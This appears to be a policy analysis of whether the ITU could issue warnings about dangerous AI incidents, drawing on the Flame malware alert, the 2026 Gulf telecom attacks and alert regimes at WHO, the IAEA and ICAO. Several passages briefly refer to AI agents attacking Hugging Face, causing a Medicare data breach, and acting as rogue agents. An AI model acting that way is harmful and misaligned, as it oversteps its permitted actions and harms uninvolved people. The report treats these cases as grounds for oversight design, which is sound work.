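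ITU staff prompted the investigation that uncovered Flame, but Kaspersky Lab did the technical work. Marco Obiso, then the ITU's cybersecurity coordinator, said in GBH's *Flame virus fuels political heat over cyber threats* (2012) that the ITU had noticed signs of a program wiping information from computers in the Middle East. It asked Kaspersky Lab to find out more. The company came across Flame while looking for that program, which it still hadn't found when it announced the discovery.

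On 29 May, Obiso described the ITU's plans in an interview for Reuters' *UN agency plans major warning on Flame virus risk* (2012). The ITU would send its member nations a confidential warning that Flame was a dangerous espionage tool that somebody could use to attack critical infrastructure. He called it "the most serious (cyber) warning we have ever put out". The ITU would also collect samples of the program and track its spread. Obiso said he thought Flame was probably built for a government, but didn't say which one.

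Telling a news agency about a confidential warning undermined the purpose of keeping it confidential. But it probably also got the main message to governments faster than a formal letter would have, and to many people who would never have seen the letter.

It is unclear whether the ITU ever sent the confidential warning, but it did publish a press statement on Thursday 31 May. In it, the ITU called for closer cooperation between governments and industry and quoted Hamadoun Touré, then Secretary-General, as saying that early warning of new threats was "vital" (ITU, 2012). The statement was much milder than Obiso's interview. The ITU didn't suggest in it that a government had built Flame, and its text didn't explain how to find the program on a computer. GBH reported that the ITU had issued an "alert", but described it as a call for global collaboration, which sounds more like the press statement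 than the confidential warning.

The ITU presented its work on Flame as part of its Global Cybersecurity Agenda, which dates from 2007. It pointed to the ITU-IMPACT partnership, which then had 142 member countries, as the channel for this kind of cooperation. It didn't cite any article of the Constitution or the Convention, and there is no sign that Touré asked the Council for approval or used the urgent-decision clause. The public statement quoted Touré, so he evidently supported it and Obiso wasn't acting against his superiors.

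Flame is the closest known precedent for an AI alert. Obiso gave the ITU's own assessment of the danger rather than passing on a government's message, and he told governments that they "should be on alert", even though the evidence came from a company. ITU staff did this in 2012, apparently without any government challenging their authority, which counts against the argument that the treaties forbid it. But one unchallenged warning is weak evidence of a legal right.

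### Who objected to the Flame warning

The critics were suspicious of the alert. According to GBH, they noted that the ITU had never issued one like it and had never drawn attention to cyber threats from Russia or China. Flame also seemed to be aimed at Iran, so people immediately suspected the United States and Israel of creating it. Obiso's remark about the "most serious" warning implies there had been others, but they may have been confidential or much less prominent.

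Jeffrey Carr, an American writer on cyber warfare, thought that Kaspersky Lab had exaggerated the danger and that the warning might have been politically motivated. He also pointed to founder Eugene Kaspersky's connection to Russian government initiatives. Obiso replied that the ITU was "not interested in geopolitics" and that the company's nationality was irrelevant.

The ITU's press statement also advertised its own Telecom World event in Dubai that October. Kaspersky Lab, which had analysed the threat, was one of the event's main partners, and Eugene Kaspersky was due to give a keynote speech there. The company therefore stood to gain from the publicity. This doesn't show that the warning was wrong, but the commercial connection could make critics uncomfortable even if they had no theory about Russia.

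No government is known to have complained about the warning itself. A senior State Department official and a member of the US Federal Communications Commission expressed alarm around a congressional hearing that week, but their concern was the ITU's ties to Russia and China in general. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the reaction of the victims' governments as "unknown".

ITU staff would face a similar problem with an AI agent. They would probably need an outside company to examine the evidence, and the companies best able to do so may compete with the agent's developer. If an American laboratory analysed a Chinese company's agent, or the reverse, people would question its motives as they questioned Kaspersky's. Asking two companies from different countries to check the evidence separately would help, but it would take longer. Staff could shorten the delay by choosing several reviewers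 before an incident, and they could disclose any business those reviewers did with the ITU.

Ten years after Flame, governments had not given the ITU a bigger role in security. Ermert reported in *Internationale Telekommunikations-Regeln* that at the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest, they rejected proposals to give it more authority over the internet and internet security. They also argued until almost the end of the conference about updating the Global Cybersecurity Agenda, the programme behind the Flame warning, and compromised by having the Council discuss proposals for an update.

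Brazil had pressed for more. Its delegate argued that poorer countries, unlike industrialised ones, would benefit from a common strategy developed at the ITU. He said governments might need a big worldwide incident before they could reach a deal. A disagreement over AI alerts might go the same way, because countries with strong security agencies of their own have less to gain from an ITU warning and more reason to worry about who controls it.

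### The attacks on Gulf networks

The 2026 case began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated across the Gulf. The UAE later gave the ITU a dated list of attacks, which appears in ITU's *Damage to civilian infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates* (2026). According to the UAE, Iranian drones hit several data centres of the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services on the first day. On 2 March an attack damaged another data centre and a satellite earth station. The UAE also reported strikes on a landing station, where an undersea cable comes ashore, on 31 March and 6 April, and on two buildings of the satellite company Thuraya on 30 March and 7 April.

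There is less independent evidence about the cables. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters*, written after Meta suspended work on a major cable in mid-March, found that nobody had yet deliberately attacked an undersea cable. The UAE reported attacks on a landing station, not on the cables themselves, so the two accounts are consistent. But a hurried warning could easily get such a detail wrong.

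Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin is not known to have made a public statement about the attacks before late April. During that time, governments made decisions in other UN bodies. According to the UAE, the Security Council condemned the attacks on 11 March, the council of the International Maritime Organization on 18 March and the Human Rights Council on 25 March. A statement from her in mid-April would therefore not have been the first by a UN body. AFP's *Gulf states urge UN to condemn Iran attacks on telecoms infrastructure* (2026) reported that on 17 April an ITU spokesperson was still confirming only that a draft resolution had arrived and would go on the agenda.

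The UAE wrote to Bogdan-Martin on Wednesday 22 April, asking her to circulate the letter to the Council and all Member States. She sent it to the Council on Friday 24 April. In her covering note, she said that she had received a letter about damage to civilian infrastructure and that the document was for the Council's information. She neither endorsed nor questioned the UAE's claims in the note.

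This is a real example of relaying, and it took two days. She seems to have attached the whole letter, in English only, including accusations that named Iran and a list of hacking groups that the UAE linked to the Iranian government. So staff in the Malta example above would have a precedent for passing on a government's message with the names left in.

However, the letter was mostly a complaint about past attacks. The part closest to a warning was the UAE's report that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had named 18 technology companies as potential targets. The Guard had done that publicly on 31 March, so the companies didn't need to hear it from the ITU more than three weeks later. The Council was also about to meet, and a Secretary-General routinely sends it documents from governments. Sending the same accusations to every government on a Saturday night would be bolder.

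### The Council's resolution

The Gulf states and Jordan had already started the political process. They sent their draft to the Council's 48 members with a letter dated 15 April. The Council opened its annual session on 28 April and adopted a resolution on 1 May, 16 days after the letter and 62 days after the first strikes. An ITU spokeswoman confirmed that the Council decided by consensus, according to The New Arab's *UN to assess Iranian attacks on Middle East telecoms* (2026).

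It was lucky that the annual session came so soon. AFP had expected a long debate, but councillors agreed on the fourth day. If the war had begun a few days after the session ended, the Gulf states would have had to get an extra meeting or wait almost six months for the Council's final meeting in November.

In the final text, *Resolution 1436* (2026), the ITU Council condemned "widespread unlawful targeting by Iran of civilian objects". It told the three Bureau directors to monitor the attacks, report on them regularly and assess the damage in Bahrain, Kuwait, the UAE and Jordan. It also told them to find enough money and people for this, including from ITU's internal budget. Bogdan-Martin was to coordinate the work and report to the Council's final meeting on 7 November and to the Doha conference.

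The UAE's state news agency, WAM (2026), called this the first ITU resolution that clearly condemned attacks on civilian telecommunication infrastructure. Earlier resolutions on Ukraine and Palestine dealt with assistance and rebuilding. If WAM is right, ITU governments went 161 years without agreeing to such a condemnation, so staff had little reason to think they could issue one themselves.

The Council based its decision partly on the ITU's commitment to promote "the safety of life", one of the clauses that might support an AI alert. It also cited an existing resolution on confidence and security in the use of information technology. Governments were willing to use these general texts to justify monitoring attacks. But the Council's decision was an instruction from governments, and it doesn't show that an official could have used the same texts to act alone.

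Councillors changed the draft before adopting it. The proposal, GCC Member States and Jordan's *Impact on civilian telecommunications/ICT infrastructure* (2026), had told staff to monitor and assess "Iranian attacks". The final version still names Iran in the condemnation but tells staff to monitor "those attacks". Although both phrases refer to the same attacks, the change left the accusation to the governments and gave staff a more neutral task.

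Another change could matter for AI. The draft listed data centres among the infrastructure essential to telecommunication services. The adopted text refers only to civilian "telecommunication/ICT infrastructure" (ICT stands for information and communication technology), though councillors may simply have wanted something shorter. Companies like Hugging Face keep their data on servers in data centres, so a Council statement that data centres fall within the ITU's concerns would have helped anyone who wanted staff to warn about attacks like the one in July.

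ITU staff described the resolution in more cautious terms than the governments had used in it. The spokeswoman told AFP that the Council had asked staff to report on "disruptions" in the four countries. In its summary of the session, ITU (2026) referred to "recent attacks" without saying who carried them out. If staff avoid naming a country that their governing body has just condemned, they would probably be even more reluctant to accuse one on their own judgement.

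### Iran's objections and its rival draft

Iran rejected the accusations on the day the Council adopted the resolution. Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Bahreini (2026), said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Ali Bahreini before ITU Council* that the claims lacked enough factual, legal and technical evidence. He argued that Iran had acted in self-defence and attacked only military targets. He also objected that the subject went beyond the ITU's technical mandate and might damage its neutrality.

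Iran's own draft would have had ITU staff assess and help repair damage inside Iran. In its *Proposal for the adoption of a new ITU Council resolution* (2026), Iran reported that American and Israeli attacks had destroyed more than 30 satellite earth station complexes and badly damaged over 38 broadcasting stations, and that more than 33 million people had lost service. Bahreini described the proposal as technical and free of any condemnation. That is hard to accept entirely, because its title referred to "acts of aggression" and its text to "unlawful armed attacks", although the resolution itself didn't name the attackers.

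The Council reached no decision on Iran's draft because its members couldn't agree, according to a diplomatic source quoted by The New Arab. But the UAE's draft had broad support, Ata (2026) reported in *Historic UAE-led resolution targets attacks on telecom infrastructure*.

Iran had a reasonable point about consistency. A broadcasting station is civilian infrastructure whichever country it is in, and a body that assesses damage on only one side will have trouble appearing neutral. The Council's defenders could answer that it was following the Security Council, which had condemned Iran's attacks. Staff who issue warnings on their own have no Security Council resolution to cite, so if they reported attacks by one country's AI agents and missed attacks by another's, they would have to defend that themselves.

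### Whether staff were monitoring before the Council asked them to

There is no public evidence that ITU staff were tracking the damage to Gulf networks before 1 May, though they may well have been doing so privately. Staff do not need a resolution to read the news or write to telecommunication ministries, and it would be surprising if nobody at the Geneva headquarters had done either.

In the first days of the war, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a UN-linked group that helps to keep communications working in humanitarian crises, published a report on outages across the region. *Middle East escalation Iran* stated that a cyberattack on 28 February had cut off an estimated 99 per cent of internet access in Iran. It is unclear what part ITU staff played in this. But the report shows that an international body can quickly publish the state of a country's networks during a war without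 condemning anyone.

The formal monitoring was much slower. The ITU's list of Council documents (ITU, 2026) includes an interim damage assessment by the Secretary-General dated 7 October, 159 days after the resolution. A month later, on the day of the Council's final meeting, Iran submitted its position on how the ITU was carrying out the resolution. Five months is too long to wait in an emergency, but the Council had asked for a careful assessment of damage in four countries, parts of which had recently been under attack, and its main deadline was in November.

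### The security of the Doha conference

Staff had clearer instructions about the war's effect on the Plenipotentiary Conference, which was due to open in Doha on 9 November. Qatar was among the countries that Iran had attacked. At the Council's spring session, the secretariat agreed to assess the situation with Qatar and the UN's security department four months before the conference. ITU said the secretariat would then convene a Council meeting if necessary.

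After the discussion in April, staff monitored security in the region and wrote a report. The Council's chairman, Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, then convened an extraordinary session on 25 August at Bogdan-Martin's request, as described in RCC's *ITU Council Holds Extraordinary Session* (2026). The discussion started from the staff report, and most councillors supported staying in Doha.

It is unclear whether 25 governments also made the formal request that the Convention requires. Either way, the arrangement made in the spring let her get a meeting without first persuading governments that one was needed, because they had already accepted that staff would judge the danger and report back if it was serious. Governments could make a similar arrangement for AI incidents.

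The process wasn't fast, though. The date four months before the conference was 9 July, and the Council met 47 days later. Nobody needed it to be faster, because the conference was still months away. The subject also helped, because governments were sending their own delegates to Doha and all wanted to know whether the city was safe, and staff didn't have to decide who was to blame for the war.

### Complaints that staff did too little

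Governments in these cases complained more about the ITU failing to help than about staff exceeding their powers. Iran, for example, reported that stations in neighbouring territories were broadcasting into the country on medium wave without authorisation. It said it had sent the Radiocommunication Bureau the official forms for reporting interference, but no effective action followed. This is only Iran's account, and the neighbours may dispute it.

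Iran also said that intruders had replaced the pictures and sound on its satellite channels. The ITU has an online system for reporting satellite interference, but according to Iran, it works only if the satellite's operator shares what it knows about the source and the government responsible for the satellite cooperates. In one recent case, Iran had to ask for the suspension of a satellite channel it was leasing, which stopped the intruders but also took Iran's own broadcasts off the air.

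Radio interference is one of the ITU's oldest responsibilities. Staff have a clear mandate, standard forms and an office of specialists, but they can't make an unwilling government or company cooperate. An AI reporting desk would have the same weakness, and probably a worse one, because it would lack the detailed rules that governments have agreed for radio. Staff could receive a report of a rogue agent immediately and then wait weeks for the developer to answer their questions.

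In 2024 the Council adopted Resolution 1424 to help rebuild the Palestinian telecommunication sector. At an ITU meeting in Geneva, Palestinian deputy minister Huda Al-Wahidi criticised the lack of progress, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Palestine Telecom Reports 74% Destruction of Gaza’s Telecom Assets Amid Israeli Aggression*. She put the direct losses in Gaza at 164 million dollars, including 580 destroyed mobile phone towers. In 2026 staff had to postpone a meeting to match donors with projects, which ITU blamed on "unforeseen geopolitical developments". The Council accepted this and told staff to continue.

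Both complaints show that a government's approval doesn't guarantee quick results, though neither is about a warning that staff should have sent. If the Council allowed staff to send AI alerts but they lacked the people and cooperation they needed, countries could reasonably expect warnings and not receive them.

Staff have an easier time after natural disasters. They provided equipment and technical support after Hurricane Julia and Cyclone Freddy, and helped 28 countries with national plans for emergency communications, according to ITU's *Report on the implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026). Governments endorsed this kind of work again in Doha, where they agreed to support disaster systems "for all hazards", according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). A cyclone differs from a rogue AI agent, which a supporter of AI alerts might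 try to count as one of those hazards. The cyclone has no owner who might dispute the warning, and governments whose networks are down usually want the help.

### Naming who is responsible

Staff spoke most boldly about Flame, when nobody had proved who made it. Obiso could call it dangerous and even suggest that a government was behind it without accusing a particular one. In the Gulf case, a warning about further attacks would have been a statement about Iran, and staff left that to governments.

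An AI incident can change from one kind of case to the other within days. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. During that time, ITU staff could have warned about the attack without accusing anyone, much as Obiso did with Flame. Any later warning would have pointed to one American company. Staff would probably find it easiest to issue an alert on their own in the first few days of an incident.

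ITU staff would also have more people to send an alert to than they once did. The number of countries with a national team for responding to cyber incidents rose from 109 in 2020 to 132 in 2024, according to ITU, though about 60 Member States still don't have one. These teams could act on a list of internet addresses or a description of an agent's behaviour without waiting to learn who owned the agent.

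All of this rests on very little evidence. The two main cases are 14 years apart and happened under different Secretaries-General. Touré may have been more willing to take risks than Bogdan-Martin, or Obiso may have told a reporter more than planned. The Gulf attacks were also part of a war that was on the news every day, so staff may have stayed quiet because they had nothing to add. They would have something to add if an AI agent carried out a secret attack known only to its victim and the ITU.

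The known cases are probably also unrepresentative, because ITU officials who discuss a threat and decide to say nothing don't issue a press statement. Outsiders can also see little of the debate on the Gulf resolution. ITU's *PROVISIONAL Summary record of the fourth Plenary meeting* (2026) appeared three months after the meeting and is available only to registered users. None of the governments involved in these cases is known to have rebuked staff for speaking out, but a diplomat who disliked the Flame warning could have complained to Touré by telephone without the public ever hearing about it.

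## How free are other UN agencies' staff to issue alerts?

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency even if the country where a disease is spreading disagrees. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have less freedom and mostly pass on what the country where an accident happened tells them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had even less freedom when it ran a website of warnings about war zones, because a country at war could block other countries' warnings from the site. ITU staff are closest to the IAEA's position, but no treaty obliges governments to tell them about a dangerous AI system.

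### The World Health Organization

WHO handles outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text with the latest changes marked. Each government must name an office that WHO can reach at all times, and WHO must keep its own contact points open. Governments confirm their contact details every year. OpenAI had no such office to contact when it emailed a public inbox about the Medicare breach.

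A government that finds an outbreak on its territory must assess it against a set form. If the outbreak might be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. Governments should also, as far as practicable, report evidence of a risk in another country, such as an infected traveller, within 24 hours of finding it. If one government hides an outbreak, WHO may therefore still learn of it from another.

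Under Article 9 of the International Health Regulations, WHO doesn't have to wait for a government to report a problem. It may use reports from other sources, which could include a newspaper or a worried doctor. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to reply with any public health information it has. But WHO only has to "attempt" to get verification, so a government can't stop the process by ignoring the request. WHO may also keep its source confidential if it has a good reason, and that protection would matter just as much to an employee reporting an AI developer.

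WHO then offers to help the country assess the danger. If the country refuses and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments, after taking the country's views into account. Much of this sharing is confidential. When a government has reported its own outbreak, WHO generally can't give other governments the details until certain conditions are met, such as the disease having spread internationally or the country being unable to contain it. WHO can publish those details only if news of the outbreak is already public and people need an authoritative account.

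The final step is to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must first consult the country where the outbreak is happening. If they agree that it is an emergency, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises on what governments should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General must consider the country's information and the committee's advice, but doesn't need consent from either.

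Governments may have found this power easier to grant because a declaration requires very little of them. The recommendations that come with it are "non-binding advice" and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

### SARS and COVID-19

WHO staff issued their best-known alerts before they had most of these powers. On 12 March 2003 they warned the world about an unexplained form of pneumonia in Asia, and on 15 March they issued an emergency travel advisory that named it severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In the following weeks WHO advised people to postpone unnecessary travel to several places, including Toronto. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew the advice about Toronto within a week.

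In May 2003, governments asked the Director-General to keep using unofficial reports and to alert other countries when necessary, after informing the government concerned. In 2005, they wrote similar powers into the regulations.

SARS is an encouraging precedent for an ITU official who wants to act first and ask for authority later. ITU staff did something similar with the Flame spyware in 2012, but governments didn't give them new powers afterwards. A new disease was also clearly WHO's business, whereas an opponent of an AI alert could easily argue that AI is outside the ITU's remit.

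COVID-19 tested the powers that WHO gained after SARS. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019 and published a notice about it on 5 January 2020. The Emergency Committee's members met on 22 and 23 January but were divided. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited for the committee to meet again before declaring an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after WHO learned of the cluster.

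Under the regulations, he could have made the declaration a week earlier, since the committee only advises. But if he had done so while his own experts were split, governments that disliked the decision could easily have attacked it. Consulting experts makes a warning more credible but can also delay it. The notice of 5 January, which didn't need a committee, is the closer model for an urgent AI alert.

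### The 2024 amendments

The 2024 amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease has spread widely or is likely to, and that it threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt society or trade. The situation must also require a rapid response from whole governments, not just health ministries. WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, but the word had no legal meaning in the regulations then.

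If a country refuses WHO's help, the amended text says that WHO "should" share information about a serious risk with other governments, where the old text said that it "may". This smaller change affects staff more directly and makes it harder to justify withholding the information. The amendments did not change the 24-hour and 48-hour limits.

Governments adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. Four governments that had rejected an earlier set of changes had an extra year. Any government could opt out by writing to WHO before a deadline, so a majority could adopt changes without binding those that objected.

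### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's rules date from the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments can evidently create a warning system quickly after such a disaster, since they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, on 26 September. It came into force on 27 October, thirty days after the first three states had agreed to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

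The Convention applies when radioactive material from an accident might cross a border and endanger people in another country. The state where the accident happened must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk. Article 4, reproduced in *ITS No. 19 of 1991* (1991) from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, requires IAEA staff to "forthwith" inform the agency's member states, other countries that might be affected and relevant international organisations. States may choose to report less serious accidents.

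The IAEA's arrangement closely resembles the ITU Secretary-General's duty to forward notices of suspended telecommunication service, but it is better suited to emergencies because the Convention also requires the agency and each member to keep a contact point available continuously. However, it gives staff no express power to announce an accident that the country responsible has denied.

The Fukushima accident in Japan was the hardest test of this system. The IAEA issued its first statement on 11 March 2011, the day the earthquake and tsunami struck. Over the following days it published the information Japan gave it, which was often incomplete, and on 17 March its Director General, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for better information. Japan, not the IAEA, rated the accident's severity on the international seven-point scale. Japan first rated it level 4, then raised it to level 5 on 18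 March and to level 7, the maximum, on 12 April.

The explosions at Fukushima were on television, so other governments knew something was wrong without hearing it from the IAEA. They wanted to know how bad it was and what might happen next, but by relaying Japan's information, the IAEA could tell them only what Japan knew and chose to share. In September 2011, governments approved an action plan asking IAEA staff to provide their own analysis of an emergency and its likely course. They didn't have to amend the Convention to do so.

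An ITU relay for AI incidents would probably have the same problem. It could forward Australia's account of the Medicare breach within minutes, but if Australia rated the impact as low, other countries would receive that rating with nothing to check it against.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Airlines had kept flying over the war zone, partly because warnings about it were scattered or incomplete. A task force suggested collecting such warnings in one place, and governments backed the idea at a safety conference in February 2015, according to ICAO (2015). The resulting public website, the Conflict Zone Information Repository, opened that April.

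ICAO staff ran the website but didn't write the warnings. Only authorised government officials could submit them, and each one named the government that sent it. A country named in a warning could "review and approve" it before the public saw it, according to ICAO's launch announcement. ICAO also couldn't override a country's decisions about closing its airspace or rerouting traffic, Air Cargo Week reported.

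The approval rule seems to have been fairly loose at first. In 2016, the Flight Safety Foundation's *Conflict Zones* reported that most notices in the repository came from countries other than the one with the conflict. A search for Saudi Arabia found two notices from the Saudi authorities and one from Germany.

ICAO's Council, which is made up of governments, then tightened the procedure. It reviewed the website on 17 June 2016 and decided to look for other ways to share the information, according to a paper in the Dutch official record, Officiële bekendmakingen. Under the new rules, which ICAO (2016) announced on 8 July, a warning would appear immediately only if it came from the country where the conflict was happening. Another country's warning could appear if the two governments didn't disagree about it.

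This gave the most control to the government that a warning would hurt most. Countries earn fees from aircraft that cross their airspace, and admitting the airspace is dangerous can suggest they have lost control of it. UN News' *UN agency unveils new online tool to reduce risks to aircraft* (2015) noted that international rules already required countries to share information about such risks promptly. Those rules hadn't kept Flight 17 out of danger.

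Participation in the website had fallen by January 2017, and ICAO closed it that December, according to *Conflict zone information repository*, a page on the site of the aviation company BoltFlight. BoltFlight attributes the decline to users choosing private systems that shared information in real time. The 2016 rules may well have contributed, since a list of warnings is much less useful if the most disputed ones are missing, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

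Governments could still publish warnings on their own websites, and the repository linked to those pages, but the approval rule kept disputed warnings out of the one place where every airline could have looked for them. If the United States could block a posting about an American company's AI agent, an ITU website might end up listing only incidents that no government objected to posting.

### Scholarly measures of staff freedom

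The Measure of International Authority is political scientists' largest effort to quantify the authority of international organisations, and it covers 76 of them. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023), the version on the dataset's website, gives yearly scores up to 2019 for the ITU, WHO, the IAEA and ICAO. It replaces an earlier version in which a small coding error affected some of the scores.

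*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) explains how the scoring works. "Delegation" is the authority that governments hand to bodies independent of them, such as a secretariat or a court. "Pooling" is the authority that governments exercise together, and it is highest when a majority can bind everyone. Both are scored from 0 to 1. The researchers look at six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, amending the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy. For delegation, they score the independence of the bodies that set the agenda, make the final decision and settle disputes. They average those three scores for each kind of decision, then average the six results.

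Across all the organisations from 1950 to 2010, delegation averaged 0.19 and pooling 0.29. Secretariats had some influence over agendas but almost none over final decisions, where delegation averaged only 0.05. Hooghe and colleagues found just two secretariats that had ever made a final decision in the areas they studied. They belonged to the Commonwealth and the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union.

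WHO's isn't on that list, although its Director-General had been able to declare health emergencies since 2007 and first did so in 2009, for swine flu. The six kinds of decision don't include declaring emergencies, so one of the most important powers that any UN official holds barely affects WHO's pooling score. ICAO's score has the opposite problem. It is one of the highest, above 0.60, because no government has a veto in any of the six areas, yet a single government could keep a warning off ICAO's website.

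The ITU's score has the same limitations. Its General Secretariat would count as fully independent, because the ITU Constitution forbids governments to influence its staff. But that independence adds to the score only where staff take part in one of the six kinds of decision, and ITU staff can't submit proposals to the Plenipotentiary Conference. The Secretary-General's duty to relay suspension notices and her power to overrule her colleagues in an emergency would probably add nothing. Two organisations could therefore have the same score even if only one of them lets its staff issue urgent warnings.

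In a second line of research, Bauer and Ege (2016) proposed measuring secretariats' capacity for independent action from their administrative structure. Bauer, Ege and Wagner (2017), in *Konzeptualisierung und Vergleich der Autonomie internationaler Verwaltungen*, applied the approach to 20 organisations, including WHO and the IAEA but not the ITU or ICAO. They measured a secretariat's ability to form its own goals separately from its ability to carry them out, using four indicators for each.

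To judge whether staff could form their own goals, they checked how many recent leaders had come from inside the organisation and how senior its research departments were. They also estimated how united the staff were, using the shares of permanent contracts and of employees from the ten most common nationalities. To judge whether staff could act on those goals, they looked at control over meeting agendas, power to penalise members, staff numbers and sources of income.

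WHO had the highest score of the 20 for its capacity to develop its own views, but a very low one for unity. Bauer and colleagues hypothesized that this might help explain why WHO reacted late to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, didn't immediately send enough medical experts and coordinated the work badly. Whatever the cause, the delay suggests that staff with the legal power to issue an alert may not use it in time.

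The ITU's main weakness in unity is its five separately elected officials, who could disagree about an alert even if all staff had permanent contracts. Neither of the indicators for unity would detect this weakness.

### What gave staff the freedom to act

The table compares the three agencies' arrangements with what the ITU has for AI incidents. The ICAO column describes the repository after the 2016 changes.

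| Feature | WHO | IAEA | ICAO repository | ITU, for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty power for staff to warn | Yes, on their own judgement | Yes, to relay a state's notice | No, only procedures set by the Council | Only a general power to publish information |
| Defined trigger | A disease risk to other countries that may need a joint response | An accident that may send radiation across a border | A government's submission | None |
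| Expert committee | Yes | None in the Convention | No known committee | None |
| Duty on states to report | Yes, within 24 hours of assessing the event | Yes, immediately | Yes, for risks in their own airspace | None, unless they suspend a telecommunication service |
| Contacts available at all hours | Yes | Yes | Not part of the website | None known |
| Can the state concerned stop a warning? | No | In practice, often, by not reporting | Yes, by disagreeing | Unclear |

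WHO's staff have the most freedom, mainly because they must consult the country concerned but don't need its agreement. Consultation delays a warning by a day or two, but a country whose agreement is required can block it altogether, as could happen at ICAO. The ITU's treaties don't require staff to consult countries or get their agreement before publishing information, so the Secretary-General is free in theory but has no procedure to cite when a government complains.

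A defined trigger also helps, because a Director-General who declares an emergency can show that the outbreak met criteria governments had already accepted. An ITU official would have to decide alone how many hacked servers justified an alert, and then defend that threshold as well as the evidence.

The ITU's older work on radio and on suspensions of service has most of these features. Its study groups include many AI experts, but nobody has asked them to advise on an attack in progress.

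A duty on governments to report would be the hardest feature to copy. National regulators can demand to know what has happened at a nuclear plant, and hospitals report unusual diseases to a health ministry, so a government can usually find out what it has promised to tell the IAEA or WHO. An AI developer may be the only one who knows what its agent did, as OpenAI was for 29 days in the Medicare case. Unless national law makes the developer tell its own government, that government would have nothing to pass on to the ITU.

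## What would governments have to approve, and would they?

ITU staff could start relaying governments' warnings about AI systems without a new vote. They would need a Council resolution, which could come in spring 2027, to relay reports from companies or research institutes. A decision of the Plenipotentiary Conference, which next meets in 2030, would be the safest basis for the Secretary-General to issue warnings on her own judgement. Governments would probably tolerate a relay for their own warnings and might accept one for companies' reports. No government is known to want the Secretary-General to issue warnings herself, and the positions governments took to Doha suggest that many would refuse to allow it.

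### Relaying a government's notice

In the most modest design, staff forward a government's warning, name that government as the source and add that the ITU hasn't checked the claims. The Secretary-General could set this up as staff practice by writing to all Member States to explain where to send a warning, who would receive it and how the sender could limit its circulation. Her authority would come from No. 98 of the Convention, which covers publishing documents sent to the ITU. This wouldn't require a vote, so she could send the letter in December 2026.

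The Secretary-General would still have good reasons to ask the Council for a resolution. A successor could drop a staff practice in a day, or withhold a warning for fear of embarrassing a powerful government. A resolution could make forwarding warnings a duty, as forwarding notices of suspended service already is. The Council could also fund a night shift. It approved the 2027 operational plan at its spring session (ITU, 2026), so a desk with its own staff would need a change to that plan or have to wait until 2028.

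Governments would find it awkward to object to the ITU forwarding another government's letter, since they might want the same service themselves. But the ITU would forward only what some government knew and was willing to tell the others.

### Relaying reports from companies and institutes

A bolder design would let AI developers, victims such as Hugging Face, and bodies like Australia's AI Safety Institute report directly to the ITU. ITU staff would forward any report that met conditions governments had agreed beforehand. Staff would check that the report was genuine and complete, but not whether it was correct.

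Governments would argue mostly about the conditions. They would have to decide which organisations could send reports, and whether a company could report a competitor's system or only its own. They would also have to decide what evidence a report must contain, such as server records or a list of internet addresses, and how long a named developer would have to reply before staff sent the report on. A 12-hour limit would still allow a warning on the first day of an attack like the one in July, but by the end of a one-week limit the attack would be over. The hardest question would be what happens if the developer's home government objects. If its objection could stop the report, the relay would have the same flaw as ICAO's website on war zones.

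The Council could probably approve this design by itself, because No. 104 of the Convention lets it give the Secretary-General extra functions. The Council has 48 members, so 25 votes would always be enough. Its next ordinary session will probably be in spring 2027, since the 2026 session ran from 28 April to 8 May. Twenty-five members could ask for an earlier meeting, but drafting the rules would probably take longer than arranging one.

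Drafting the reporting rules could be slow. At the 2025 World Telecommunication Development Conference, Egypt led an AI resolution under which the ITU would offer developing countries technical assistance and training. iAfrica reported that it took more than ten days of negotiations over 12 formal sessions, even though nobody risked being accused of anything under it. The 2026 Council session lasted 11 days, so governments would need to agree on most of the rules before councillors arrived in Geneva.

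Some governments might deny that the treaties let the Council deal with AI agents. The Council could then ask all Member States for a provisional solution under No. 79 of the Convention. On a strict count, 98 governments would have to agree. If the Council wrote to them in early May 2027 and gave them six weeks to reply, the result could come in late June.

### Warnings on the Secretary-General's judgement

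In the most ambitious design, the Secretary-General decides that the evidence is good enough and warns the world in the ITU's name. She would need experts who could interpret an AI agent's records at short notice and authority that could survive a complaint from a powerful government.

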